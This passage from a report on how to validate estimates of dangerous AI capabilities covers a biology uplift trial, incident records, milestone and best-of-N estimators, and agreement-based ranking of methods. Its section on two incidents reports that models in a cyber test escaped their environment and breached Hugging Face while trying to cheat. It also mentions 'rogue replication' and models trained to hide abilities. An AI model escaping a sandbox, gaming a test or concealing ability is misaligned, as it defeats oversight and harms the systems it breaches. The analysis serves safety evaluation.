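A retest can set a lower bound on the true level, which is sometimes enough to rank two estimates. In the earlier invented example, method A rated a model's cyber capability at 4 out of 10, method B at 7 and method C at 8. If a retest with better elicitation shows that the true level is at least 6, B is closer than A, because every level above their midpoint of 5.5 is nearer to 7 than to 4. To rank C ahead of B, the retest would have to show a level above 7.5.

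However, no retest can put A ahead of B. Ranking methods by retests alone therefore rewards those that give high estimates, and a method that rated every model at 10 would never lose a comparison. Retests count against methods that don't correct for a weak test set-up, which can be true of time horizons, item-response scores and the highest level detected. To detect overestimates, evaluators need an outcome that can fall below a method's estimate.

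### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a randomized laboratory trial that could provide an outcome to compare with earlier estimates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked without human guidance. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block their questions. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

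Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

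The individual tasks gave more information. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and 18% produced the virus, compared with 12%. At assembling DNA, the group with AI did slightly worse, at 16% against 18%. Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It put the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits agree by coincidence.)

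*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made numerical predictions before the results were known. The trial's designers had also assumed success rates when they decided how many people to recruit. The intervals in the last row for the two rates and the gap between them were calculated from the counts using standard formulas.

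| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 95% interval for the result | 3–14% | 2–13% | −10 to +7 | 0.24–2.62 |

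Whether the trial contradicts these predictions depends on how one measures uplift. All four predicted success rates for people with AI are above the trial's upper limit of 13%. All four predicted gaps between people with and without AI are above the upper limit of 7 points, although the superforecasters' gap is only slightly above it. But all four predicted ratios between the two groups are within the trial's interval.

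The choice of measure also changes the ranking. Parry and colleagues found that virologists predicted the success rates worst and superforecasters best. But the virologists' ratio of 1.3 is the closest of the four to both the observed 0.8 and the pooled estimate of 1.42. Each group's ratio is calculated from two medians, so it isn't quite a forecast that any one person made. The success rates matter more for public safety because they determine how many people could do the work, and the virologists' predictions of them were far too high. Everyone was predicting the same trial, so the whole survey counts as only one result.

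### What the trial leaves standing

Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices themselves, but on written and coding problems, and reports that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people without it, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

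That interval begins almost exactly where the trial's ends, but the two can't be compared directly. Its limits are ratios of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), whereas the trial's are ratios of success rates. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, the lower limit of 2.63 corresponds to an accuracy of about 12%, which is 2.4 times the original and falls inside the trial's interval. The central result, a rise from about 5% to over 17%, is a ratio of roughly 3.5 and falls outside it.

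The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes a similar comparison in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In that study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. CSIS notes that the result doesn't cover carrying out the protocol.

The trial therefore doesn't refute what either study claimed. It counts against methods that predict the same large uplift in the laboratory as on written tasks. It also makes a fivefold average uplift on a typical laboratory task in mid-2025 very unlikely, though a doubling, no effect and a slight loss all remain possible.

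Equivalence tests, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, make this more exact. They give fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 would support a claim that the uplift on a typical task was less than fivefold, but not that it was less than twofold. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence against such a doubling.

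A low result also can't refute a high estimate of what a model could do for its best user. METR notes that a trial measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. In this trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and a more practised user might have got more help. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences when asked for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

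The trial's age also limits its value as evidence. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes about two such trials a year as a check on the faster benchmark-based methods. Forecasters' median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. With 77 people per group, those rates would produce about five and eight successes, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a repeat of the same size.

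Learning the result changed estimates of harm only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. In the original survey, the median rose to only 0.7% when forecasters imagined a future trial with a fivefold uplift. Even a dramatic laboratory result would have settled little about the chance of an outbreak, which also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one and what obstacles they face.

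### Two real incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. These incidents are evidence about estimation methods only when compared with what earlier estimates implied.

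METR's original task suite gave time horizons of about two hours for the leading Claude models of that period. A spying campaign takes much longer, but attackers can divide the work into short tasks and give them to a model one at a time. The campaign is therefore consistent with METR's figures, though it is evidence against treating a two-hour horizon as a limit on how large an attack a model could contribute to.

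Before the July breach, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered two dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which AI systems spread copies of themselves beyond human control. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Extrapolating over the next six months, METR expected further development to stay low-risk if trends held, but it did not rule out a break in the trend. The breach doesn't refute the judgement, because it came after those six months and was neither of the two dangers.

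AISI's estimates gave more warning of an event like this. AISI had found that in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. In May 2026, it added that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. In April 2026, it had left open whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The breach of a working company's systems is evidence on that question, although it involved OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's.

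The breach shows that any estimate that put such an attack beyond the AI systems of mid-2026 was wrong, whether it came from a set of tests or an expert. It can't be used to rank METR's methods against AISI's, because neither organisation had published a probability for an event of this kind.

The Hugging Face episode reveals a gap in some risk models. The method of Murray and colleagues starts with the number of attackers, but this episode had no attacker in that sense, because the AI models were trying to cheat on a test. CSIS treats the episode as dangerous capability combined with misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. A calculation that counts only human attackers gives this route zero probability, even if its other numbers are accurate.

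### What an incident record depends on

The chance that a year brings a recorded incident of some kind is

*P* = *c* × *a* × *f* × *d*,

where *c* is the chance that AI systems are capable of the attack, *a* is the chance that someone (or some system) attempts it, *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail, and *d* is the chance that somebody detects the attack and reports it. Each factor assumes that the earlier ones have come out in the attack's favour. Capability is only one of the four, so incidents can become more or less common while capability stays the same.

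Suppose method A estimates *c* at 0.6 and method B estimates it at 0.2. If both use *a* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, A implies a 3% chance of a recorded incident in a year and B implies 1%.

Suppose A is right about capability, and developers believe it and strengthen their safeguards until *f* is 0.02. The chance of a recorded incident falls to 0.3%. The year will almost certainly pass without one, and anyone who compares that outcome with A's original 3% may call the warning a false alarm. If developers had instead trusted B and relaxed their safeguards until *f* was 0.4, the chance would have been 6%. Incidents that would show a warning was right become less likely when developers act on it and more likely when they are falsely reassured. Incident records are therefore biased against alarming methods in the cases where those methods did some good.

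Evaluators can limit this bias by recording two forecasts from each method in advance, one assuming the existing safeguards and one assuming stronger safeguards, and scoring only the forecast that matches the safeguards in place. They can also count attempted attacks that safeguards blocked, even though no harm followed.

Changes in detection cause a different error. If *d* rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because companies start reporting more, recorded incidents double and capability may appear to have risen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If so, a lack of recorded attacks is fairly good evidence for now that few have succeeded. That evidence would weaken if later models attacked more quietly, and the quieter models might well be the more capable ones.

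The other factors can change too. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a small set of closed models. When a model's weights are public, its developer can't see or block an attacker's requests, so *f* rises and *d* falls. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign partly because the attackers were using a model that Anthropic ran.

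### How long a quiet record has to be

Quiet years are evidence against a method that predicts many incidents, but they accumulate slowly. Take the two methods that imply yearly chances of 1% and 3%. In a quiet year, the 1% method had given a probability of 0.99 to what happened and the 3% method had given 0.97. The likelihood ratio in favour of the 1% method is therefore multiplied by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. To reach a ratio of 20 takes

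*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 2.996/0.0204 ≈ 147 years.

After five years without a major outbreak, the ratio is only 1.11. It would take about 745 such years to tell apart the forecasters' median estimates of the chance of a major outbreak, which were 0.3% in general and 0.7% after an imagined fivefold uplift.

Even these figures assume that no incident occurs. If the true chance is 1% a year, there is a 77% chance of at least one incident within 147 years. A single incident multiplies the ratio by 3 in favour of the 3% method, which cancels the evidence from about 54 years without an incident. Stronger safeguards slow the comparison further. With *f* at 0.02, the two methods imply yearly chances of 0.1% and 0.3%, and separating them takes about 1,495 years without an incident.

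The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of a serious incident stays constant, although developers release new models every few months. No AI system will be in use long enough for a record without serious incidents to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Such a record can rule out only much larger estimates. If one method estimated a yearly chance of 1% and another estimated 50%, five years without a serious incident would be about 30 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second.

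Evaluators can compare methods sooner using milder events, because these happen more often. Suppose two methods imply yearly chances of 10% and 30% that an AI system breaks into a company without doing serious damage. About 12 years without such a break-in would be 20 times as likely under the 10% estimate as under the 30% one. Ten companies without a break-in could provide the same evidence in little more than a year if their risks were independent, but they rarely would be, because the companies face many of the same models and attackers. To use this record to judge estimates of severe harm, evaluators would also need to know how often a minor break-in leads to a serious one.

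## Trials in which the true answer is known

Real outcomes arrive slowly and depend on much more than a model's capability. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing estimation methods on cases where they know the answer. They either set the answer in a computer simulation or measure it with a procedure that is accurate but too expensive for routine use. They can then calculate each method's bias and mean squared error directly. It is harder to show that the most accurate method in such a trial would also be the most accurate on a real dangerous capability.

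### Simulated models

In a simulation, researchers assign a capability level to each imaginary model and a difficulty to each imaginary task. They use a formula to convert these into each model's chance of passing each task. They then draw passes and fails at random according to those chances, and give the methods only the results.

Suppose researchers simulate thousands of results for the earlier item-response example, in which a model with an ability of 3 passes 73% of tasks of difficulty 2. A method that uses the same formula works backwards from 73% to the right answer, 3. Now suppose the simulation includes weak elicitation, with tools that break in 20% of attempts and make the model fail. The pass rate falls to 0.8 × 73%, or about 58%, and the method's estimate falls to 2.3. A second method assumes that tools break at this rate and corrects for it.

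| Simulation (true ability 3) | Estimate without correction | Estimate with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tools always work | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Tools break in 20% of attempts | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Each method ranks first in the simulation that shares its assumptions, so whoever designs the simulation can unintentionally decide the ranking. Simulations are good at exposing faults in a method's computation, such as coding mistakes or estimates that need more data than anyone has, but they can't show which assumptions hold for real AI systems.

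In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Each simulated model had a single capability level, and these levels rose steadily from model to model until a chosen date and faster after it. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers used the method to estimate capabilities from the benchmark scores, then fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

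When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm then raises that probability to only about 23%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.23. Measuring the false alarm rate required simulations, because nobody knows for certain when real progress sped up.

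On real benchmark results, the same procedure found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such signals only as a reason to investigate further.

Real models differ from the simulated ones in ways that could make the method's errors larger. Claude models, for example, do better than their general score predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, whereas each simulated model had only one level of ability. The simulation also assumed normally distributed noise. When the researchers checked this assumption on real data, one statistical test was consistent with it and three rejected it. The simulation tested for a change in the trend, which a method could detect while still misjudging individual models. To rank methods by how well they recover each model's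 level, researchers would have to run several methods on the same synthetic scores and compare each estimate with the model's assigned level.

Researchers can also give simulated models deliberate flaws. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes artificial agents with specified strengths and weaknesses. One has object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, but gets confused when the goal could be in many places. It passes 95% of tests with fewer than three other hiding places, 75% with three to five, 60% with five to ten, and 30% with more than ten. With equal numbers of tests in each group, it would pass 65% overall. A method that took 65% as a measure of object permanence would be wrong, because the agent has that ability and fails because of the number of hiding places. Flaws like this make a simulation more realistic,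 but its designers can include only the flaws they have thought of.

### Two shortcuts and a slow check

Real AI models have flaws that nobody designed, so a trial on a real model can reveal errors that a simulation leaves out. The researchers then have to measure the true answer. To find how often a model completes a task, they can run the whole task many times and count the successes. This is too slow when success is rare, so Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed two shortcuts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*.

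The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure its success rate there. The estimate for the whole task is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where *p*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i*. If the rates at three stages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, *P* is 0.006. Full runs would show a success only about once in 167 attempts, and 100 full runs would have a 55% chance of showing none at all. With 100 attempts at each stage, the milestone estimate has a standard error of about 39% of its value. Getting the same precision from full runs would take about 1,080 of them.

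Expert best-of-N is for tasks on which the agent gets stuck even with milestones. At each step, the model proposes *N* possible continuations, and evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, the method multiplies its estimate by

1/(*i*(*i* + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model needed, and the lower the estimate of what it could do alone.

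*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both shortcuts with 100 full runs on each of ten tasks. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. For the milestone method, the agent made 100 attempts at each stage, continuing from a randomly chosen successful attempt at the previous stage. For expert best-of-N, the expert guided three runs per task, choosing from 16 continuations at each step.

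| Task | Success rate in full runs | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Solve puzzles to find the next file | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |

Both methods underestimated the success rate on every task. The average error was about 14 percentage points for milestones and 55 for expert best-of-N. On seven of the ten tasks, the measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for the milestone estimate.

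### Where the errors came from

The success rates in the table count any run with a correct final answer. To find the cause of the milestone method's bias, Højmark and colleagues regraded the same full runs, counting a run as a success only if the agent also submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. The average success rate fell to 46%, within 2 points of the milestone estimates, and only one task's rate was outside its confidence interval. The method was therefore good at estimating how often the agent succeeds by the prescribed route. Its bias came almost entirely from successes by other routes, such as skipping a stage or completing the stages in a different order.

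The one exception under strict grading was the program-modification task. Only seven of the 100 attempts at its first stage succeeded, and their solutions were a poor basis for the second stage. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the 1% measured under strict grading. The starting solution can therefore make the estimate too low or too high.

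Expert best-of-N has an arithmetic error. When almost any continuation would make progress at a step, the model needs no help and the estimate should barely change, but the method cuts it at least in half. Eight such steps reduce it to 1/256 (0.4%) or less. The method estimated 0.4% for the eight-stage doubling task, which the model completed in 96% of full runs.

Recalibration, which corrects a method from its own record of errors, can't fix this. Someone could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until its estimate matched that of a hard task. The two tasks would then have the same estimate but very different success rates, so no formula could convert the estimate into the right rate for both. The milestone method's bias is also hard to correct, because it ranged from less than 1 point on the doubling task to 40 points on the file puzzles, depending on how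 many other routes to success the agent found.

The milestone method came closer than expert best-of-N to the measured success rate on nine of these ten tasks. The exception was program modification, where the measured rate was 3%, the expert method estimated 0.8%, and the milestone method estimated 0.1%. That exception deserves attention because both methods are meant for tasks that a model rarely completes, and this was the only such task in the trial. But one task can't establish which method is better for rare successes, and the 3% comes from three successes in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

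More full runs would help, but the number needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. To measure a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 20% of its value, evaluators would need about 250,000 full runs. They can therefore check the shortcuts thoroughly only on tasks where success is common enough to measure with full runs, and those tasks don't require shortcuts.

The results are historical, since both models are far behind those of 2026. The flaw in expert best-of-N would affect any model, because it lies in the formula. The size of the milestone method's bias could easily have changed. Newer models may be better at finding routes the evaluators did not plan for, which would make the bias larger.

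### Milestones and repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed results from a four-milestone task to work out what milestone results imply about repeated attempts. Two Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues had estimated the chance of success in a single run to be below 1 in 2,700.

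The risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress a failure erases. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent given up to 185 attempts has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same failures support that claim for only up to 10 attempts.

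These are calculations from a model of the task, and nobody has compared them with full runs. They assume that an agent is never more likely to pass a milestone during a real attempt than when it starts from a point the evaluators prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a task has two milestones, and one hidden factor lets the agent pass both in 10% of cases and neither in the rest. Testing the milestones separately and multiplying the pass rates gives 10% × 10% = 1%, a tenth of the true rate. Full runs would expose the error if evaluators could do enough of them.

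### A precedent from economics

Robert LaLonde ran a well-known trial of estimation methods in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). Economists often estimated the effect of job training by comparing trainees with people in national surveys and adjusting for differences between the two groups. They had many ways of adjusting but couldn't tell which ones worked without knowing the true effect.

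LaLonde took his reference from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s that gave temporary jobs to people with poor employment prospects. The programme chose participants at random from the eligible applicants, so comparing participants with the rest gave an unbiased estimate of its effect. LaLonde then replaced the real control group with people from national surveys and tried to recover the effect with the methods economists normally used.

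In the randomized comparison, men who had taken part earned $886 a year more than those who had not. The participants earned over $15,000 less than men in one of the surveys, and adjusting for age, education and race still left a gap of about $8,000. More elaborate methods often came closer to the experimental result, but their estimates differed, and some that passed the standard statistical checks were still far from it.

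Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba (1999) defended newer methods in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They used propensity scores to compare trainees with people who had a similar estimated chance of entering the programme. They included only the 185 of the 297 participants who had more complete records of past earnings, and their estimates were close to the experimental estimate for these men, which was $1,794. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd (2005) replied in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that this success depended heavily on which men and variables the analysis included. The same methods had large errors on other subsets of the same data.

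The dispute shows how fragile a ranking from a single trial can be. Using a different subset of men from the same programme doubled the reference value and changed which methods looked accurate. Ten tasks chosen by one research team could be just as unrepresentative of the tasks that matter for dangerous capabilities.

### When a ranking carries over

Researchers have also tested evaluation methods on AI models trained to withhold a known ability. A ranking of methods from any of these trials is useful only if it also holds for systems whose true capability is unknown.

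The reference must measure what evaluators care about. In the trial by Højmark and colleagues, the milestone method looked nearly unbiased when only the prescribed route counted as success, but seriously biased when any correct answer counted. An evaluator worried about harm should use the second result, because an attack does the same damage whichever route the model takes. The people running each method also must not know the true answer, just as they wouldn't with a real system, because they may otherwise adjust their settings until the estimate looks right.

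The hardest condition to meet is that the errors in the trial resemble those in real use. Suppose that in a trial one method has no bias and another reads 2 points too high, and that both have a variance of 1. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 1 + 2² = 5, so the first method wins easily. On a real system, weak elicitation lowers both estimates by δ points. The errors become

1 + δ² for the first method and 1 + (2 − δ)² for the second.

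The second method is more accurate whenever δ is greater than 1. Evaluators can't observe δ, but retests with stronger elicitation give a lower bound on it. If a retest raises the first method's estimate by 1.5 points, δ is at least 1.5, so the trial's ranking is wrong for that system.

Researchers can partly check for such reversals by making the tasks harder, adding noise, or breaking the agent's tools more often, and seeing whether the same method still performs best. If it does, the ranking is more likely to hold in conditions they haven't tried. If the order changes, as it did on the rarest task in the milestone trial, they know which conditions to study next.

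The main objection to all these trials is that cases built for a trial may lack the sources of error that matter most in real ones. Researchers can't include a route to success that nobody has thought of or a form of elicitation that nobody has invented. A method could do well in every trial and still badly underestimate a real system, so success in a trial is only modest evidence for a method.

Failing a trial can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Real dangerous capabilities are usually harder to estimate than the ability to double a number, so there is little reason to trust a method on them if it gives a 0.4% chance of success to a model that succeeds 96% of the time. The elicitation example shows one exception, in which a method that failed the trial did better in real use because two errors cancelled out. That exception doesn't apply to expert best-of-N, because its formula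 makes estimates too low and weak elicitation would lower them further.

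## Ranking methods by how far they agree

Evaluators can also rank methods without any known answers, new results or later outcomes, by comparing the methods' estimates for the same AI models. If the methods make independent errors, whatever their estimates have in common comes from the models' true levels, and the rest is error. This fails when methods make the same mistake, because the shared mistake also makes their estimates agree.

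### Working out errors from agreement

Suppose methods A, B and C each rate a large number of models. Write θ for a model's true level, so that each estimate is

*X* = θ + error.

The covariance of two methods measures how much their estimates rise and fall together across models. To calculate it, evaluators take each estimate's difference from that method's average, multiply the two methods' differences for each model, and average the products. If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true level θ, every product that involves an error averages to zero. Only the variance of θ remains, so cov(A,B), cov(A,C) and cov(B,C) all equal var(θ).

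Real methods use different scales. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the number of points by which each method's estimate rises when θ rises by 1. Then cov(A,B) is *ab* × var(θ), and the other two covariances follow the same pattern. The scales of B and C cancel out of

cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) / cov(B,C) = *a*² × var(θ),

which is the variance of the true level in A's units. Evaluators can calculate the left-hand side from the estimates alone. When they subtract it from the total variance of A's estimates, what remains is the variance of A's errors. Swapping the letters gives the same result for B and C.

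Suppose all three methods use the same scale, with a true variance of 1 and error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimates then have total variances of 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. The covariance between each pair is 1, so the formula gives 1 × 1/1 = 1 for the true variance, and subtracting this from each total recovers the three error variances.

The formula can't detect a constant bias. If C read 3 points too high on every model, its covariances would not change. The average gap between two methods shows that at least one of them is biased, but not which one.

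If errors are normally distributed, evaluators would also need about 455 independent models for an 80% chance of distinguishing A's error variance of 0.25 from B's 0.5.

### When two methods share an error

Now let B and C share an error. B might be a score fitted to benchmarks and C a panel of experts who have seen the same benchmark results. If their errors have a covariance of 0.5, cov(B,C) rises from 1 to 1.5, and the formula gives these error variances:

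- A: 1.25 − (1 × 1/1.5) ≈ 0.58
- B: 1.5 − (1 × 1.5/1) = 0
- C: 2.0 − (1 × 1.5/1) = 0.5

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error variance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Estimate if B and C share an error | 0.58 | 0 | 0.5 |

A is the most accurate method, but it now ranks last, and B appears to have no error. The formula treats the error that B and C share as part of the true level, so A appears inaccurate because it doesn't share that error.

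In this example, the errors of B and C have a correlation of 0.71. But B overtakes A in the ranking once the correlation passes about 0.19, and C overtakes A at about 0.63.

Suppose instead that weak elicitation adds the same extra error, with a variance of 0.5, to all three methods. The true error variances become 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5, but the formula still gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It ranks the methods correctly but makes each one look more accurate than it is.

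### Yes-or-no judgements

Many decisions require only a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a model is above a danger threshold. Dawid and Skene (1979) studied how to estimate the accuracy of such judgements when nobody knows the right answers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple way to rank the judges.

They use balanced accuracy, π, which is the average of two rates: how often a method says yes when the answer is yes, and how often it says no when the answer is no. Guessing gives 0.5. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the covariance of methods *i* and *j* is

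cov(*i*,*j*) = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − *b*²),

where *b* is the share of cases whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no.

For example, three methods might have balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with half the models dangerous, so that *b* is 0. The covariances are then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the first method, the three-method formula gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.9.

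The factor 1 − *b*² is the same for every pair, so evaluators can rank the methods without knowing how common dangerous models are. But if only 10% of models are dangerous, the factor is 0.36, which makes the covariances about a third as large as they would be if half the models were dangerous. Evaluators then need more cases to distinguish them from noise.

The result depends on three assumptions. The cases must be independent draws from one population. Among cases with the same true answer, different methods' errors must be unrelated. Most methods must do better than guessing, because reversing every answer from every method would leave the covariances unchanged.

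When there are more than three methods, Parisi and colleagues rank them by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This eigenvector gives each method one number, and together these numbers come closest to reproducing all the covariances. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies a later version of this technique, which still assumes independent errors, to particle physics. Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky (2019) developed a related approach that also produces a combined ranking of the cases.

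In simulations with 100 methods and 600 cases, the most accurate method ranked first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. This held even when 33 of the methods belonged to what Parisi and colleagues call a cartel, a group that tracks something other than the truth. They had malicious advisers in mind, but methods that all rely on the same faulty test runs would have a similar effect.

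A cartel can dominate the ranking if its members agree closely enough. When its target is unrelated to the truth, the group with the larger sum of (2π − 1)² dominates, where π is a method's balanced accuracy, measured against the truth for honest methods and against the cartel's target for its members. Ten honest methods with π = 0.7 have a sum of 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Three cartel members with π = 0.9 have a sum of 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so they would outweigh the ten honest methods.

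The researchers also tried 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 real data sets from fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. They knew the right answers but did not use them to rank the algorithms. The independence assumption held approximately in some data sets, but in others many algorithms made identical errors. The researchers combined the algorithms' answers with an iterative procedure that needs a starting guess. Starting from a vote weighted by the estimated accuracies gave a median accuracy at least as high as starting from a simple majority vote, even where the errors were not independent. These tests mostly measured the accuracy of the combined answers, so they are weaker evidence that the ranking of individual algorithms was right.

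### Looking for shared errors

Three methods have three covariances, which the formula can always fit, so evaluators get no warning that B and C share an error. A fourth method, D, makes a check possible. If all the errors are independent, then

cov(A,B) × cov(C,D) = cov(A,C) × cov(B,D) = cov(A,D) × cov(B,C).

In the example where B and C share an error, the first two products are 1 and the third is 1.5. This mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which pair is responsible, because A and D could also have caused it by sharing an error.

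Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use many such comparisons to find which methods share errors. They score each pair of methods by adding up the mismatches across all the sets of four that include the pair, then put two methods in the same group if their score is high. On data from a competition to detect mutations in DNA, the groups resembled the true pattern of shared errors, which they could calculate because the organisers had released the answers.

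*Crowdsourcing Regression* (Tenzer, Dror and colleagues, 2022) gives a check for numerical estimates. The check subtracts one method's estimate from another's for the same case, which removes the true level and leaves only the difference between their errors. If the methods' errors are independent, the difference between A and B should be unrelated to the difference between C and D. With the shared error above, the two differences have a covariance of −0.5.

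They also calculated how much error-sharing between methods their ranking method can tolerate. With *m* ≥ 5 methods, the errors have a unique solution only if fewer than (*m* − 1)/2 pairs share an error. With ten methods, that allows at most 4 of the 45 pairs. An error common to four methods affects six pairs, which exceeds this limit.

The method did well in tests with known answers. Tenzer and colleagues applied it to 12 participants' predictions for about 2,500 cases in a contest to predict protein concentrations. Without using the answers, the method found that at least two participants were highly inaccurate, and the participant it ranked first was among the most accurate. The researchers also trained ten algorithms on each of 17 other prediction tasks. On 15 of these, the combined prediction was more accurate when they allowed for a few shared errors than when they assumed that all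 errors were independent.

The method requires the average of the true values to remove each participant's bias, and nobody knows the average true level of a dangerous capability. Without that average, evaluators could still compare how much the methods' errors vary, as they can with three methods.

No check of this kind can detect an error that every method shares equally. Jaffe and colleagues note that the same judgements could come from methods that each track the truth with independent errors, or from methods that all track a single hidden source, which may or may not be the truth. If every method relies on test runs with the same weak elicitation, the covariances look the same as they would if the runs showed what the models can really do.

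### Nine AI judges

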